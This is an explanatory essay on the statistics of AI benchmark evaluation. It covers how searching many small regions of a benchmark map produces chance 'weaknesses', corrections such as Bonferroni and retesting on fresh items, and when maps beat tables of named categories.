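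Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the prompts are not a random sample of easy tasks, and the mix of errors partly reflects those models' weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) provides some independent evidence of the visual problem, because models also showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 questions about visual tasks that are easy for people. Neither study needed a map to find this problem, because sorting the errors under ordinary headings was enough.

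### How a search can invent failures

Dividing a benchmark more finely leaves fewer items in each group. In an analysis of MMLU's college physics questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B trails Qwen3-14B overall, by 58.8% to 69.6%, but leads on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). The percentages imply 14 questions on special relativity and six on electromagnetism, so the smaller model leads by two questions on the first topic and one on the second.

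Searching many small groups for low scores makes the problem worse. Suppose an evaluator divides a map into 200 regions of 25 items each, and the model has an 80% chance of being right on every item, wherever it lies. There are no weak regions to find. The chance that a given region nevertheless scores 60% or lower, meaning 15 or fewer right answers, is

$$\sum_{x=0}^{15}\binom{25}{x}\,0.8^{x}\,0.2^{25-x}\approx 0.0173$$

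On average, 200 regions would produce about 3.5 such scores (200 × 0.0173), with a 97% chance of at least one. An evaluator could easily look at the items in the worst region, notice that several contain dates or negation, and publish a convincing explanation of a weakness that doesn't exist.

The count of 200 also understates the problem if the analyst chooses the regions after seeing the results. An analyst who moves a border to include two more failures, or redraws the map with a different feature, is in effect searching many more regions than the final map shows. The thousands of "model gaps" that researchers found with sparse autoencoders probably include many that arose by chance in this way, and the shape of a footprint drawn around a model's successes can also be partly due to chance.

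### Safeguards against chance failures

Evaluators should publish at least a confidence interval with each region's score. For 15 right answers out of 25, the usual 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so 25 items give only a rough estimate. But this interval excludes the true value of 80%. An interval designed for one region can still make a chance failure look real when that region is the lowest-scoring of 200.

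The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of regions tested. The table compares it with two other safeguards. The last column gives the chance of detecting a region where the model's true accuracy is only 50%.

| Procedure | Result needed to report a region | Expected false alarms | Chance of detecting the weak region |
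|---|---|---|---|
| Search 200 regions, no correction | 60% or lower | 3.5 | 89% |
| Search 200 regions with Bonferroni's correction | 44% or lower | 0.02 | 35% |
| Test only ten regions chosen in advance, with the same correction | 52% or lower | 0.02 | 65% |
| Search 200 regions, then test the low ones on 25 fresh items each | 60% or lower both times | 0.06 | 78% |

Bonferroni's correction removes nearly all the false alarms but misses the weak region about two times in three. Choosing ten regions in advance does better if the weak region is among them. Retesting on new items gives the best balance here and doesn't require the evaluator to guess where the weakness is. Only about four or five regions need retesting, which takes a little over 100 new items. The evaluator must fix each region's border before collecting the new items, which have to be independent of the old ones, since rewording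 the same 25 questions could reproduce the same chance result.

A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Ailem and colleagues used it when they tested, prompt by prompt, whether similar meaning goes with similar results. This correction suits a first search, where an evaluator can tolerate a few false leads because testing on fresh items will rule them out.

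All the figures in the table assume that items are independent, but related items are not. Suppose a region's 25 items are five versions of each of five questions, and a model always gets all five versions of a question right or all five wrong. The region then contains only five independent results, and the chance of a score of 60% or lower rises from 1.7% to 26%. *Humanity's First Exam* therefore computes its intervals by resampling whole families of related prompts instead of single prompts. A map needs the same precaution, especially because it is designed to place similar items together.

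### Maps compared with tables of named categories

A table of results by named category has three advantages over a map. Readers know what "counting objects" means without studying a projection, the categories usually exist before anyone sees the results, and there are few enough categories that each contains many items. If the same 5,000 items form ten categories of 500, the standard error of an 80% score falls from 8 percentage points to 1.8.

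Large categories can hide small failures. If a category of 500 items contains 25 on which the model's accuracy is 50%, and its accuracy on the rest is 80%, the category's expected score is 78.5%, which looks normal. Failures can also cut across categories. Suppose a suite covers law, medicine, history and engineering, and in every subject a tenth of the items need both specialist knowledge and long chains of inference. If a model gets 40% of those right and 90% of the others, its expected score is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85% in all four subjects, and a table of scores by subject shows no weakness. On a map with knowledge and inference as its axes, the items with 40% accuracy would be together in one corner.

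*Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on legal research, shows a real failure of this type that was found without a map. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Averaged across models, the pass rate ranged from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. The benchmark also labels questions that require reconciling several or conflicting authorities. Their pass rate was 20.4% (95% interval 16.1 to 24.9), compared with 29.9% (26.4 to 33.4) for the other questions. The gap appeared for every model and persisted after adjustment for the number of grading criteria and sources.

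Somebody had to think of that label first. A map might help by drawing attention to a combination of features that nobody had thought to tabulate. Tabulating every pair of features would also reveal any weak combination of two, and a decision tree trained on the same features could find the weak combination and describe it in words, such as "knowledge above 3 and inference above 3". A map is most likely to be worth making when a failure depends on several features that change gradually together, so that no single cut-off or pair of labels isolates it. Even then, the projection must happen to keep those features apart.

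To test whether a map adds anything, an evaluator could use half of a suite's items to build the map, a category table, a set of two-way tables and a decision tree. Each method would mark a fixed number of weak regions covering the same share of items. The evaluator would then collect new items inside and outside these regions, matched by category, and run the model on them. If the model fails more often on items in the map's regions than on other items from the same category, the map has identified weaknesses that the category table missed. If those regions also reveal failures that the two-way tables and the tree did not flag, the gain comes from the map itself and not just from the features used to build it. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 85% to 75% with 80% probability takes about 250 independent items in each group, which is manageable for most evaluators.
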